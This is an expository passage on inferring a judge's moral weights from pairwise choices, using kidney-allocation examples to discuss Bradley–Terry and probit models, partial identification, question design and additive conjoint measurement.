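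Real observers have a limited number of answers, usually to many different pairs, and choose the weights that make those answers most probable. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove an error bound for such weights. The bound uses the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which measures how much each feature varies across the comparisons and how much the features vary together. The matrix is singular exactly when the differences don't span the feature space. If it is nearly singular, some combinations of weights can be badly wrong even though others are accurate. Zolnouri and Cayci add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal to keep the bound finite, but this adds a term to the bound that more comparisons don't directly reduce.

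They also assume that the learner has to infer the feature values, and more comparisons don't directly reduce the error from inferring them either. The same problem could arise with kidneys if the observer's forecast of life-years differed from the judge's.

Estimating the exchange rate between two features precisely takes many answers, even with well-chosen pairs. If our judge answers the life-year question and the dependant question 100 times each, the estimate of 2.5 life-years per dependant has a standard error of about 1.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take about 2,200 answers to each question.

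### Comparisons that come with an exact degree

The observer would need far fewer answers if the judge could state exactly how much better one option is. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) study this kind of data in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but interpret its result as a degree of preference between 0 and 1 instead of a probability. A degree of 0.731 then means that the better option is better by exactly 1, and the judge has to state it only once. Their options are *trajectories*, or sequences of states and actions, and a choice between two patients is the one-step case.

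Their Proposition 1 concerns a learner that fits every degree exactly. If chains of comparisons link all the trajectories in the data, the learned reward differs from the true one by the same constant for every trajectory. Without such chains, two groups of trajectories could have different constants.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to learn a separate reward for each of several values, such as efficiency and sustainability, and then combine these rewards using an agent's weights. Proposition 2 shows that adding a constant to any of the rewards leaves the combined ranking of the trajectories unchanged. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also preserves the ranking, but scaling only one reward would change how it trades off against the others.

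Proposition 3 restricts the reward to a linear function of p features, in which case p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover its weights exactly. The trajectories are well chosen exactly when the matrix whose rows are their total feature values, each followed by a 1, has rank p + 1. This is the spanning condition again, because subtracting one trajectory's row from all the others leaves p differences that must be independent.

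With three features, four patients are enough. One is a reference patient, and each of the others exceeds her in only one feature. The first has five more life-years, the second has one more dependant, and the third has waited ten years longer. If the judge favours these three over the reference patient to degrees of 0.731, 0.622 and 0.731, the observer can work out the weights from those three answers.

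Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that in practice a learner generally doesn't know whether the reward is linear or how to choose the trajectories, and so should expect to need many more than p + 1 of them. With only the minimum number of patients, the learner also can't detect a mistake, because there are as many weights as equations, as in the hospital example. Testing the weights requires more patients. If the weights are right, the judge will give a degree of 0.881 to a patient with ten extra life-years. If she gives 0.80, the second five life-years count for less than half as much as the first five, and a single weight per life-year is wrong.

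People may also be unable to state exact degrees. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them instead to rate each option on a scale, then using the ratings in place of the rewards in the formula. Ratings of 4 and 3 then give a degree of 0.731, whatever the judge meant by one point. If she spread her ratings over ten points instead of five, the gaps between them would roughly double, and so would her weights.

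### Noise and the size of the weights

Weights inferred from frequencies have the same defect, in this case because of noise. A second judge with the same reward function might be twice as noisy, so that her log-odds are only half the difference in reward. She would favour five extra life-years 62.2 per cent of the time, an extra dependant 56.2 per cent and ten extra years of waiting 62.2 per cent. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to her answers gives weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05, which are half as large as before but imply the same exchange rates.

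A weight of 0.5 on dependants for one person and 0.25 for another doesn't show that the first cares more about dependants, since the second may be less consistent. The same person may also seem to care less about everything when tired. Rescaling each person's weights so that their absolute values sum to 1 removes this effect of noise, so two people who differ only in consistency get the same weights.

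The size of a weight also depends on the units. A weight of 0.2 per life-year equals 2 per decade, which exceeds the weight on a dependant. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A short route through a city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, although it is less efficient. Which value is "more important" to her depends on how one measures them.

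The exchange rates are reliable only if the judge is equally noisy in every comparison. Suppose the original judge finds questions about dependants upsetting and is twice as noisy when she answers them. She now favours the patient with an extra dependant only 56.2 per cent of the time, while her answers about life-years stay the same. The observer infers that a dependant is worth 1.25 life-years, half the true figure, and he cannot detect the error from the three frequencies.

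### The choice of noise law

Other curves can replace the logistic one. The judge may perceive each patient's reward with a random error and pick the patient who seems better at that moment. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) explains that this gives the Bradley–Terry model if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every option. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, it gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve. Fitting these models is called logistic regression and probit regression, respectively.

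The choice between the logistic and normal laws can change the exchange rate between life-years and dependants. Suppose a judge favours 15 extra life-years 95.3 per cent of the time and one extra dependant 62.2 per cent of the time. Under the logistic law, the reward differences are 3 and 0.5, so a life-year is worth 0.2 and a dependant is worth 2.5 life-years. Under the normal law, the differences are about 1.67 and 0.31 in units of the noise, so a life-year is worth 0.111 and a dependant is worth about 2.8 life-years.

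Suppose one patient would gain eight more life-years than the other, who has three more dependants. The logistic weights imply that the judge thinks the first patient should get the kidney, while the normal weights imply that she thinks the second should. The two observers have seen the same frequencies and differ only in the distribution they assume for her errors.

The two curves would have given closer rates if the questions had involved smaller differences. With five extra life-years chosen 73.1 per cent of the time, instead of fifteen chosen 95.3 per cent of the time, the normal law gives a rate of 2.53. The curves have nearly the same shape in the middle but diverge near 0 and 100 per cent, so moderate frequencies are safer to use than extreme ones.

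An observer could in principle use three patients, A, B and C, to find out which law is right. If the judge chooses A over B 73.1 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, she should choose A over C 88.1 per cent of the time under the logistic law and 89.1 per cent under the normal law. This test requires no assumption about features. But even if the other two frequencies were known exactly, the judge would have to compare A with C about 4,000 times before the gap of one percentage point was twice the standard error.

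### Axioms from which such models follow

Cousins and colleagues ask what a judge's frequencies must be like for a model of this kind to describe them. They write H(A, B) for the probability that she chooses A over B, and state several axioms, of which four matter here:

- *Complementarity*: H(A, B) = 1 − H(B, A), so it makes no difference which patient comes first.
- *Weak transitivity*: H(A, C) is a continuous function of H(A, B) and H(B, C), and the function is the same for all patients.
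- *Codomain span*: for any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another patient whom she beats with exactly that probability.
- *Noninteractive compositionality*: if one changes two features of a patient, the frequency with which the judge prefers the original to the doubly changed patient depends only on the frequencies for each change by itself.

Their Theorem 3.4 shows that complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span together imply

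H(A, B) = σ(h(A) − h(B)),

where h gives every patient a single number and σ is a smooth rising curve, such as the logistic or the normal. The idea behind the proof is that codomain span lets the observer build a ladder of patients, each of whom beats the next slightly more than half the time. Because of weak transitivity, the number of rungs between two patients determines how often one beats the other. Rungs add up, so a patient's position on the ladder can serve as her reward, and σ converts a number of rungs into a probability.

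Cousins and colleagues stress that weak transitivity doesn't presuppose a single underlying scale of value. That is true of the axiom alone, but the three axioms together imply such a scale. Anyone who doubts that a judge has one therefore has reason to doubt at least one of the axioms.

Codomain span is the least realistic of them. In one of the two kidney studies whose data Cousins and colleagues use, each patient had four features with three possible values each. This makes 81 possible patients, far too few to produce every probability. For a finite or countable set of patients, they prove a result from complementarity alone, but it rules out almost nothing. If the patients have scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, no two pairs have the same difference in score, so a function can turn each difference into whatever frequency the judge showed. This works even for a judge who prefers A to B, B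 to C and C to A.

If the axiom of noninteractive compositionality also holds, Theorem 3.4 shows that h(A) is a sum of one term for each feature, with each term depending only on that feature. Suppose our judge favours a patient with five extra life-years 73.1 per cent of the time and a patient with an extra dependant 62.2 per cent of the time. Under the logistic law, these rates correspond to log-odds of 1.0 and 0.5, which add to 1.5, so she must favour a patient with both advantages 81.8 per cent of the time. The axiom fails for a judge who thinks that a dependent child counts in a patient's favour only if the patient will live long enough to bring the child up. Cousins and colleagues don't expect it to hold for everyone. They also offer a weaker axiom that lets the value of some features change the effect of others, and models built on it predicted real participants' choices at least as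 well as logistic regression did.

A sum over features need not be a weighted sum, because each term may be any function of its feature. For example, the second five life-years may count for less than the first five, or any number of dependants may count the same as one. To obtain weights, Cousins and colleagues add an assumption they call σ-linearity, which states that σ⁻¹(H(A, B)) = w·(A − B) for some list of weights w. With a logistic σ, Theorem 3.6 then gives the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features, and with a normal σ it gives probit regression. This last step involves little derivation, because σ-linearity is the model's own equation with σ⁻¹ applied to both sides. The axioms support additivity, but not a fixed weight per life-year. Cousins and colleagues say that linearity depends on the domain and needs its own justification.

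The axioms also don't determine the noise law. Theorem 3.7 selects the logistic curve using an axiom that Luce proposed in 1959 for choices among three or more options. Under this axiom, adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the others. This is doubtful when options are similar. Suppose a judge chooses patient A over patient B two times out of three, and we add a third patient with the same features as A. The probabilities of choosing A, the new patient and B must then be in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, so B's chance falls from a third to a fifth. But a judge who first decides which kind of patient should have priority would leave B's chance at a third.

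### Whether one person's judgements vary in this way

Cousins and colleagues present their axioms as a description of an ideal judge and acknowledge that real people sometimes violate transitivity and complementarity. The Bradley–Terry model requires more than the axioms. A person has to change her answer to the same moral question more often when the options are closer together, at the rate the noise law predicts, and each answer has to be independent of the others, as Zolnouri and Cayci assume in their proof.

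Moral rules of thumb can produce a quite different pattern. Cousins and colleagues simulated several judges who use rules that people had described in interviews about kidney allocation. One judge counts the features that favour each patient, chooses the patient with the higher count, and picks at random if the counts are equal. If one patient has an extra dependant and the other would gain five more life-years, she chooses each patient half the time, and she does the same if the gain is twenty life-years. No pair of positive weights fits both frequencies, since a dependant would have to be worth exactly 5 life-years and exactly 20. The same frequencies would come from a person who never hesitates but puts dependants first on half of all days and life-years first on the other half.

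The kidney data offer only a weak test of the model. Boerstler and colleagues collected them to find out how stable moral judgements are, and published them in 2024. They showed each participant 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days, and six of the pairs came up twice every day. Each participant therefore gave at most 20 answers to each repeated pair. A judge who favours five extra life-years 73.1 per cent of the time in the long run could easily choose them anywhere from 11 to 18 times out of 20. Those counts would give estimates of her weight per life-year ranging from 0.04 to 0.44.

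Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated pairs before fitting their models, so that the remaining pairs would be a random sample. This left an average of about 383 answers from each of 15 participants in one study and about 330 from each of 40 in the other. They then scored each model by how often it predicted the chosen patient. This score hardly depends on the noise law, because a model can predict the right patient and still be quite wrong about how often the participant would choose her. Two versions of their model, one using the logistic law and one using no probabilities, were about equally accurate.

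A frequency near 50 per cent is also ambiguous. In the Bradley–Terry model it means that the two patients are equally good, but a person may also waver because she finds them impossible to compare. Drago and colleagues point out that researchers commonly discard comparisons that people decline to decide. They propose a model in which a person can prefer either option, be indifferent, or call the two incomparable. It assumes that people judge by several objectives, and that they answer "incomparable" more often when those objectives favour different options.

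If that model is correct and the comparisons are varied enough, the observer can still identify each feature's weight in the sum of all the objectives. He needs a greater variety of comparisons, though. With three features, he needs at least six different lists of differences instead of three. The separate objectives are harder to recover. Even if the observer fixes by convention how strongly people react to conflict, he can identify two objectives only up to swapping their names, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can produce the same answers.

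Some people give the same answer every time, perhaps because they remember what they answered the day before or follow a principle that settles the case. The observed frequency is then 0 or 100 per cent, so the log-odds are infinite and no finite weights reproduce the answers exactly. Certainty also conflicts with weak transitivity, because if a judge always prefers both A and B to C, those two frequencies can't determine how often she prefers A to B. The observer learns only which option such a judge prefers in each comparison.

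## Weights from verdicts without frequencies

Even if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same case, her verdicts limit the weights that an observer can attribute to her. If she prefers patient A to patient B, then her weighting w must make w·(A − B) positive. The weightings that do so lie on one side of a flat surface through the all-zero weighting, so her verdict rules out the half-space on the other side. The weightings consistent with all her verdicts form a *cone*, meaning that any positive multiple of a consistent weighting is also consistent, and so is the sum of any two.

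We can measure the weights in life-years, so that a life-year has a weight of 1. Our judge then gives a dependant a weight of 2.5 and a year of waiting 0.5. The observer assumes that life-years count in a patient's favour but doesn't know the other two weights, d for a dependant and t for a year of waiting. Suppose he hears four verdicts.

| The judge prefers | to | so |
|---|---|---|
| patient A | patient B | d < 2.5 + t |
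| 1 more dependant | 2 more life-years | d > 2 |
| 6 more years of waiting | 1 more dependant | d < 6t |
| 1 more life-year | 1 more year of waiting | t < 1 |

Komarova (2013), in *Binary choice models with discrete regressors*, finds bounds from such conditions by eliminating one weight at a time. Here, a suitable d exists only if its lower limit, 2, is below both its upper limits, 2.5 + t and 6t. For 6t to be above 2, t must be above 1/3. So t lies between 1/3 and 1, and d lies between 2 and 3.5. Neither range can be tighter, but some combinations within them are impossible. For example, if t is 0.4, d must be below 2.4.

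### What a limited set of levels can show

More verdicts usually narrow the cone but may never reduce it to a single weighting. Suppose patients differ only in life-years gained and dependants, each of which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If one patient is better on both, the verdict tests only whether the weights are positive. In every other informative pair, one patient would gain p more life-years and the other has q more dependants. The judge favours the patient with more dependants exactly when d, the weight of a dependant relative to a life-year, is greater than p/q. Since p and q run from 1 to 3, the only possible thresholds are 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 3/2, 2 and 3.

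Our judge prefers one dependant to two life-years, and three life-years to one dependant, so d is between 2 and 3. The observer could ask her about all 120 pairs of such patients repeatedly without learning whether d is 2.1 or 2.9.

Verdicts identify the weights less precisely at the ends of the scale. With these levels, a judge who values a dependant at four life-years gives the same verdicts as one who always puts dependants first and uses life-years only to break ties, so an observer can't tell a high exchange rate from a refusal to trade.

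With levels from 0 to 10, there are 63 thresholds, including our judge's exchange rate of 5/2. For her, five extra life-years exactly balance two extra dependants, so if she can say that two patients are equal, the observer finds her rate exactly. If a judge's rate is 2.6, the observer can only place it between the nearest thresholds, 5/2 and 8/3. This judge's totals for two different patients always differ by at least 0.2 life-years, so a small enough change in her rate reverses none of her verdicts.

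### Why a tie is worth more than a preference

*Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2026) shows how preferences and ties affect the set of possible weights. A preference gives an inequality, which may make the set smaller. An exact tie gives an equation, which lowers the set's dimension, reducing a region to a line or a line to a point.

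With n features, n − 1 independent ties therefore determine the weights up to scale and sign, and one preference settles the sign. For our judge, five life-years balance two dependants, and one dependant balances five years of waiting. These two ties give the weights on life-years, dependants and years of waiting in the proportions 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.1.

However, exact ties are rare. They occur only if the judge's exchange rates happen to match a pair of patients who could exist, and the judge with a rate of 2.6 never meets such a pair. People also call things equal when the difference is too small to matter to them. Suppose this second judge does so whenever two patients' totals differ by less than 0.3 life-years. She says that five life-years equal two dependants, and the observer wrongly concludes that her rate is exactly 2.5. If he then asks about eight life-years and three dependants, she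 calls those equal too, which implies a rate of 8/3, and no positive weights satisfy both equations.

If he knew how large a difference she ignores, he could treat each answer as a pair of inequalities. The first answer would put her rate between 2.35 and 2.65, and the second between about 2.57 and 2.77. Together they leave a range of 2.57 to 2.65, half as wide as the range that error-free preferences gave.

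### Noise of unknown shape

The cone also describes what an observer can learn from a judge who makes mistakes if the observer doesn't assume a noise law such as Bradley–Terry. Econometricians have studied this problem since the 1970s, when Charles Manski began working on choices with errors of unknown distribution. The central assumption is that the error in a comparison has a median of zero, whatever the features of the two options, so the judge chooses the better option more than half the time.

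Only the majority verdict in each pair is informative, because the spread of the errors may vary from pair to pair. A judge who chooses one patient 95 per cent of the time need not see a larger gap between the two patients than in a pair where she chooses one 73 per cent of the time. Using only majority verdicts discards the information about strength of preference, but the verdicts stay correct even if the judge is noisier about dependants than about life-years.

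Assuming that errors average zero would not be enough. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, and the judge's error is −1 nine times out of ten and +9 the tenth time. Her errors average zero, yet she chooses B 90 per cent of the time.

Manski's *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (1985) showed that, under the median assumption, two conditions are enough to identify the weights up to scale. The first is the earlier spanning condition, that the feature differences do not all lie in a smaller subspace. The second is that at least one feature with a nonzero weight varies continuously over the whole number line, whatever the values of the other features.

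A continuous feature helps because the observer can vary it gradually to find where a judge's majority verdict switches. The observer gives one patient an extra dependant and gradually increases the other's advantage in life-years. For the judge with a rate of 2.6, the majority verdict switches at exactly 2.6 life-years. Repeating this for other combinations of features gives the remaining weights. If life-years never differed by more than 2, her majority verdict would never switch. An unlimited range guarantees a switch for any weights, but a range wide enough to contain the switching points would also suffice. Manski also proved that the weights are not identifiable if the features are bounded and every comparison stays some distance from a tie, as with the judge whose totals never come closer than 0.2.

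If every feature is discrete, the majority verdicts generally leave a polyhedron of possible weightings. Komarova's 2009 working paper of the same title gives an example with one feature at eleven levels, another at eight, and a constant. The true weights are 1 on the first feature and −0.5 on the second, and the constant is 1.25. An observer who knows the majority verdict for all 88 combinations can conclude only that the constant is between 1 and 1.6 and that the second weight is between −0.6 and about −0.43.

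Komarova then simulated 5,000 choices from this model, with errors whose spread depended on the features. Logistic and probit regression estimated the constant at 1.48 and 1.51, respectively. Both estimates are within the range consistent with the verdicts, but well above 1.25. The regressions narrowed the range to a point by assuming a noise distribution that was false in this simulation.

Finer levels reduce the problem. If life-years come in steps of one year, comparing them with a single dependant narrows the judge's rate to a range of width 1. Comparing them with three dependants narrows the width to a third, if the life-years go high enough. Steps of one month would divide each range by twelve. Komarova proves similar bounds for problems with more weights.

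An observer can also get more from coarse levels if he assumes that errors have the same distribution for every pair, even if he doesn't know its shape. A larger difference in reward then always means a higher frequency, so he can compare frequencies. If levels again run from 0 to 3, our judge prefers three life-years to one dependant as often as she prefers one dependant to two life-years, because the difference in reward is 0.5 in both cases. Since these frequencies happen to be equal, the observer can infer that 3 − d equals d − 2, so d is 2.5. For the judge with a rate of 2.6, the second frequency is higher than the first, which shows only that d is above 2.5, and no other comparison of frequencies lowers the upper limit of 3. As *On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models* (2023) notes, discrete features prevent point identification even if the errors are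 independent of the features.

### What sampling does to ties and cones

Ties cause a problem when answers are noisy. With levels from 0 to 10, our judge is equally likely to choose five life-years or two dependants, but in any set of answers one side will usually be slightly ahead. An observer who follows the majority will place her rate between 7/3 and 5/2 if life-years lead, and between 5/2 and 8/3 if dependants do. A larger sample doesn't help, because each side is still equally likely to lead.

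Khan and colleagues prove that several established estimators behave like this with discrete features. They keep returning, at random, one of several larger regions around the right set instead of settling on the set itself. The remedy is to repeat the estimate on many smaller random samples of the data and keep only the weights that appear in clearly more than half of the results. In the example, each region appears about half the time, but the boundary value of 5/2 belongs to both, so it is the only value kept. Khan and colleagues applied the method to the 2019 British general election and obtained a set of lower dimension than the older estimator did.

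Sampling error can also leave the cone empty. Komarova analysed whether 753 married women had paid work, given their education, experience, age and number of young children. The women had 670 different combinations of these features, and no weighting fitted the majority decision for every combination. At least 587 of the combinations each belonged to only one woman, so the majority decision was usually one person's decision, and it isn't surprising that some of these decisions conflicted.

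Komarova tried several ways of choosing weights that fit nearly everything, and the results differ a great deal. If the weights agree with as many of the women's decisions as possible, a young child counts against working about as much as 5 years of education count for it. If they misclassify as few combinations as possible, the figure is between 8.7 and 12.5 years. If they minimise the total size of the errors, it is 7.5 years. Two of these methods give a range less than 0.2 years wide, but this precision reflects only how little the weights can vary once one has decided which errors to tolerate.

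### Choosing the questions

An observer who can choose which pairs to ask about needs few of them. With levels from 0 to 10, he can sort the 63 thresholds and use binary search, as Amin and Singh did with gambles, each time asking about the middle threshold of those left. For the judge with a rate of 2.6, the search goes as follows.

| Life-years against dependants | She prefers | Her rate is |
|---|---|---|
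| 1 against 1 | the dependant | above 1 |
| 2 against 1 | the dependant | above 2 |
| 4 against 1 | the life-years | between 2 and 4 |
| 8 against 3 | the life-years | between 2 and 8/3 |
| 7 against 3 | the dependants | between 7/3 and 8/3 |
| 5 against 2 | the dependants | between 5/2 and 8/3 |

Asking six questions works as well as asking about every possible pair. The judge with a rate of 2.5 would give the same first five answers and report a tie on the sixth.

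Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, extend this idea to any number of features. They start with a box that contains all the candidate weightings. At each step, an algorithm computes a centre of the remaining region and constructs two imaginary outcomes that a judge with those central weights would rate equally. The real judge's answer then removes roughly half the region. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the initial box and ε is the acceptable error. Making the weights ten times as precise therefore adds only a fixed number of questions per feature.

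The method constructs each pair of outcomes as needed, so it works best if features can take any value. Some features, such as the number of dependants, can only be whole numbers. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the outcomes to make them easier to read, but if the rounded features have few levels, the limits on what we can infer from verdicts apply again.

They also assume that the judge doesn't make mistakes. One wrong answer permanently removes the true weighting, and the observer then searches the wrong part of the box. The observer won't notice, because each question divides the remaining region, so some weightings fit either answer. Shi and Knox regard this freedom from conflict as an advantage, but random answers would also leave a small, consistent set of weightings. To find out whether a judge follows a weighted sum, the observer has to ask about some pairs on which all the remaining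 weightings agree, since only those answers can contradict all of them.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, choose questions more simply. They draw many imaginary outcomes at random and calculate, for each pair, the smallest and largest difference in reward that the surviving weightings allow. If both differences have the same sign, all the surviving weightings rank the pair the same way, so there is no point in asking about it. Among the remaining pairs, they choose the one with the widest gap between the smallest and largest difference. They treat a verdict of "equally good" as an equation that sets the two rewards equal.

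They also ask only about outcomes that differ in at most two features, which they expect to be easier to judge. This loses little information when the features are continuous, but it can lose more when they have only a few levels. The verdict for patient A over patient B involved all three features, and it ruled out combinations of d and t that comparisons of two features at a time may be unable to separate.

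Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated lockdown policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Its reward functions matched the intended reward's ranking of outcomes more closely than those a language model wrote directly. The verdicts came from a known reward function or from a language model, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well people would answer such questions.

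### When the remaining weightings agree

Even if several weightings survive, they may all agree on a new case. The four verdicts at the start left d anywhere from 2 to 3.5. Suppose one patient would gain three more life-years than another and has waited a year longer, but has one fewer dependant. The difference in their totals is 3 + t − d. Since d is below 2.5 + t, this difference is always more than 0.5, so every surviving weighting favours the first patient. If she had not waited longer, the difference would be 3 − d, which could be positive or negative, and the verdicts so far would not decide the case.

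Komarova proposes this as a general test. For any new case, one calculates the lowest and highest differences that the surviving weightings allow. If zero is not between them, the prediction is safe. The calculation has to use the whole set of weightings, not just the separate range for each weight. In the first case above, the ranges alone would have allowed a difference as low as −0.17, leaving the prediction uncertain.

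Once the judge has given a verdict on every pair that can arise, the remaining weightings all produce the same verdicts, because any that didn't match the judge's have been ruled out. With levels from 0 to 3, every rate between 2 and 3 leads to the same policy, which is to favour the patient with more dependants unless the other would gain at least three life-years for each extra dependant. Someone who only has to decide such cases could use that rule instead of weights.

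An early machine ethics project took roughly this route. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson and colleagues describe a prototype adviser for health workers whose duties conflict, based on Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics. The duties are *prima facie*, meaning each one holds unless a stronger one overrides it, so the program must decide which is stronger in a given case. It learns to do this from ethicists' verdicts by inductive logic programming, which searches for a general logical rule that fits a set of examples. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that, for a type of dilemma with three duties and 18 possible combinations, the program needed only four of the combinations as training cases to find a principle that covered the other 14.

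The project produced a decision principle and didn't need to find a unique weight for each duty. Training on only four cases is less remarkable given that there were only 18 in all. Those four verdicts don't by themselves imply the other fourteen, so the program had to assume that a general rule of the right form would carry over, much as an observer who fits weights assumes that the features add up.

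A rule or a cone that is good enough for one set of cases can fail on another. If a new treatment lets one patient gain five more life-years than another, someone may have to weigh those years against two dependants. A rate of 2.2 life-years per dependant favours the life-years and a rate of 2.8 favours the dependants, although they agreed on every case with levels from 0 to 3. The same thing happens without any new kind of patient if a hospital has two kidneys and compares pairs of recipients by adding up their features, because the differences between pairs can be twice as large as those between single patients.

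## Whether moral judgements obey any single set of weights

Inferring weights from a judge's answers makes sense only if the answers follow some set of weights, and consistent answers don't guarantee that. Suppose a judge can rank all possible patients from the weakest claim to the strongest without contradicting herself. She then has a reward function, because the ranks can serve as rewards. But her ranking may be impossible to reproduce by giving each feature a number and adding the numbers. Measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent comparisons, gives the exact conditions under which a ranking can be reproduced this way.

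### Which rankings a sum can reproduce

The economist Gérard Debreu published such conditions in 1960. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey found similar ones independently in 1964, and the subject became known as additive conjoint measurement. With two features, the question is whether some function f of life-years and some function g of dependants exist such that the judge always prefers the patient with the higher f + g. This is less demanding than a weighting, since f may rise steeply at first and then flatten out.

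One condition is *independence*. If the judge prefers 10 life-years to 5 when neither patient has dependants, she must also prefer 10 to 5 when both have two, because the dependants add the same amount to both totals.

Another condition, *double cancellation*, is less obvious. The table shows how a judge ranks nine patients, from 1 for the weakest claim to 9 for the strongest.

| Life-years gained | No dependants | 1 dependant | 2 dependants |
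|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 15 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so the judge satisfies independence. Yet no sum reproduces her ranking. She puts 5 life-years and one dependant above 10 life-years and none, so

f(5) + g(1) > f(10) + g(0).

She also puts 10 life-years and two dependants above 15 life-years and one, so

f(10) + g(2) > f(15) + g(1).

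If we add the two inequalities, f(10) and g(1) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves f(5) + g(2) > f(15) + g(0). She should therefore prefer the patient with 5 life-years and two dependants to the patient with 15 life-years and none. But she gives the first patient rank 4 and the second rank 6.

In her ranking, a second dependant raises a patient by only one place if he would gain 5 life-years, but by three places if he would gain 10. She may have a good reason for this, since dependants may matter more to her if the patient will live long enough to bring them up.

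Passing the test is weak evidence that someone's judgements follow a sum. There are 42 ways to rank these nine patients without ties so that more life-years or more dependants always raise a patient's rank, and a sum can reproduce 36 of them. Someone who picked one of the 42 at random would pass six times out of seven. With more levels of each feature, the ranking must also satisfy longer chains of comparisons, so the test is harder to pass by luck.

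To prove that f and g exist, Luce and Tukey also assumed *solvability*, which means that for any change in one feature, some change in the other exactly offsets it. They also assumed that enough small differences can add up to any large one. Under these conditions f and g are unique, except that one can add a constant to each or multiply both by the same positive number. Luce and Narens (1983) describe additive representations as unique up to a positive linear transformation. With three or more features, double cancellation follows from a stronger form of independence, in which the trade-offs within any group of features never depend on the remaining features.

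Verdicts without frequencies can reveal so much because solvability guarantees exact ties, which let the observer use one dependant as a unit of measurement. He asks how many life-years without a dependant are exactly as good as 5 life-years with one. Our judge, who values a dependant at 2.5 life-years, answers 7.5. He then asks the same question about 7.5 life-years with a dependant, and she answers 10. When he asks about 10, she answers 12.5. Each increase is worth one dependant, so all the increases are worth the same.

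A second judge multiplies a patient's life-years by 1.5 for each dependant. Her first answer is also 7.5, but her next answers are 11.25 and about 16.9. Her ranking can still be written as a sum, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, as Luce and Narens note. The sum is the natural logarithm of the patient's life-years plus about 0.41 for each dependant. Nobody can tell from her verdicts whether she multiplies or adds. But she gives life-years no fixed weight, so an observer who assumed one would misdescribe her judgements. To fit a weighted sum of life-years and dependants, a ranking must therefore have equal steps in life-years as well as meet all the conditions for a sum.

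Features with few levels usually don't satisfy solvability, which is why verdicts about them so often left a range of possible weights.

### Importance, ranges and the averaging model

A consideration with a larger weight isn't necessarily more important, because the size of a weight depends on the units. How much a feature affects decisions also depends on its range. Our judge's weights are 0.2 per life-year, 0.5 per dependant and 0.1 per year of waiting. If patients can differ by up to 39 life-years, 5 dependants and 14 years of waiting, these features can change the totals by up to 7.8, 2.5 and 1.4 respectively. But if every patient on the list would gain between 10 and 14 life-years, life-years can change the totals by at most 0.8, less than waiting time can.

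An observer who rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, and the weights to sum to 1, would give life-years a weight of 67 per cent on the first list and 17 per cent on the second, even though the judge hasn't changed her mind. Whether life-years matter more to her than dependants depends on how many of each are being compared.

Some considerations, such as the severity of a patient's suffering, have no natural unit. For each of these, the observer has two unknowns, a *scale value* (how severe the suffering seems to the judge) and a weight (how much she cares about suffering). An adding model uses only their product, so if the judge sees suffering as half as severe but cares about it twice as much, her totals stay the same.

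The psychologist Norman Anderson, who had no connection with the MedEthEx project, studied a model that can separate the two. He proposed that people often average the facts they receive:

rating = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)/(w₀ + w₁ + w₂),

where each s is a scale value, each w is a weight, and w₀ and s₀ belong to the person's initial impression. To keep the example simple, suppose that the initial impression has no weight. A judge rates the strength of patients' claims from 0 to 10. If she knows only that a patient would gain many life-years, her rating is 9. If she knows only that he has one dependant, it is 5. With a single fact, the weight cancels, so these ratings are the scale values. If she gives 8 to a patient with both advantages, then

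(9w₁ + 5w₂)/(w₁ + w₂) = 8,

so w₁ is three times w₂. Under an adding model, the ratings of 9 and 5 would be the products of weight and scale value, and the patient with both advantages would get 14, which tells the observer nothing new.

The example also shows how to test for averaging. Learning of the dependant lowers the rating from 9 to 8, although a dependant counts in a patient's favour. In 1965 Anderson reported the same effect in people's impressions of strangers. People liked a stranger less when the description contained two highly favourable adjectives and two mildly favourable ones than when it contained only the two highly favourable ones.

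The averaging model needs ratings on a scale with equal steps and descriptions with different numbers of facts. If every patient's file lists the same features, and each feature has a constant weight, the denominator never changes and averaging gives the same ranking as adding. Even when some files leave facts out, a judge who adds may guess them, and her rating will then drop when a patient turns out to have fewer dependants than she assumed.

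### The case for weighing

A fixed weighting requires more than the common idea of weighing moral considerations. More than one consideration must matter, each must have a strength that others can exceed, and these strengths must stay the same from case to case and combine by addition. Many philosophers accept that considerations compete without accepting that their strengths are constant or additive.

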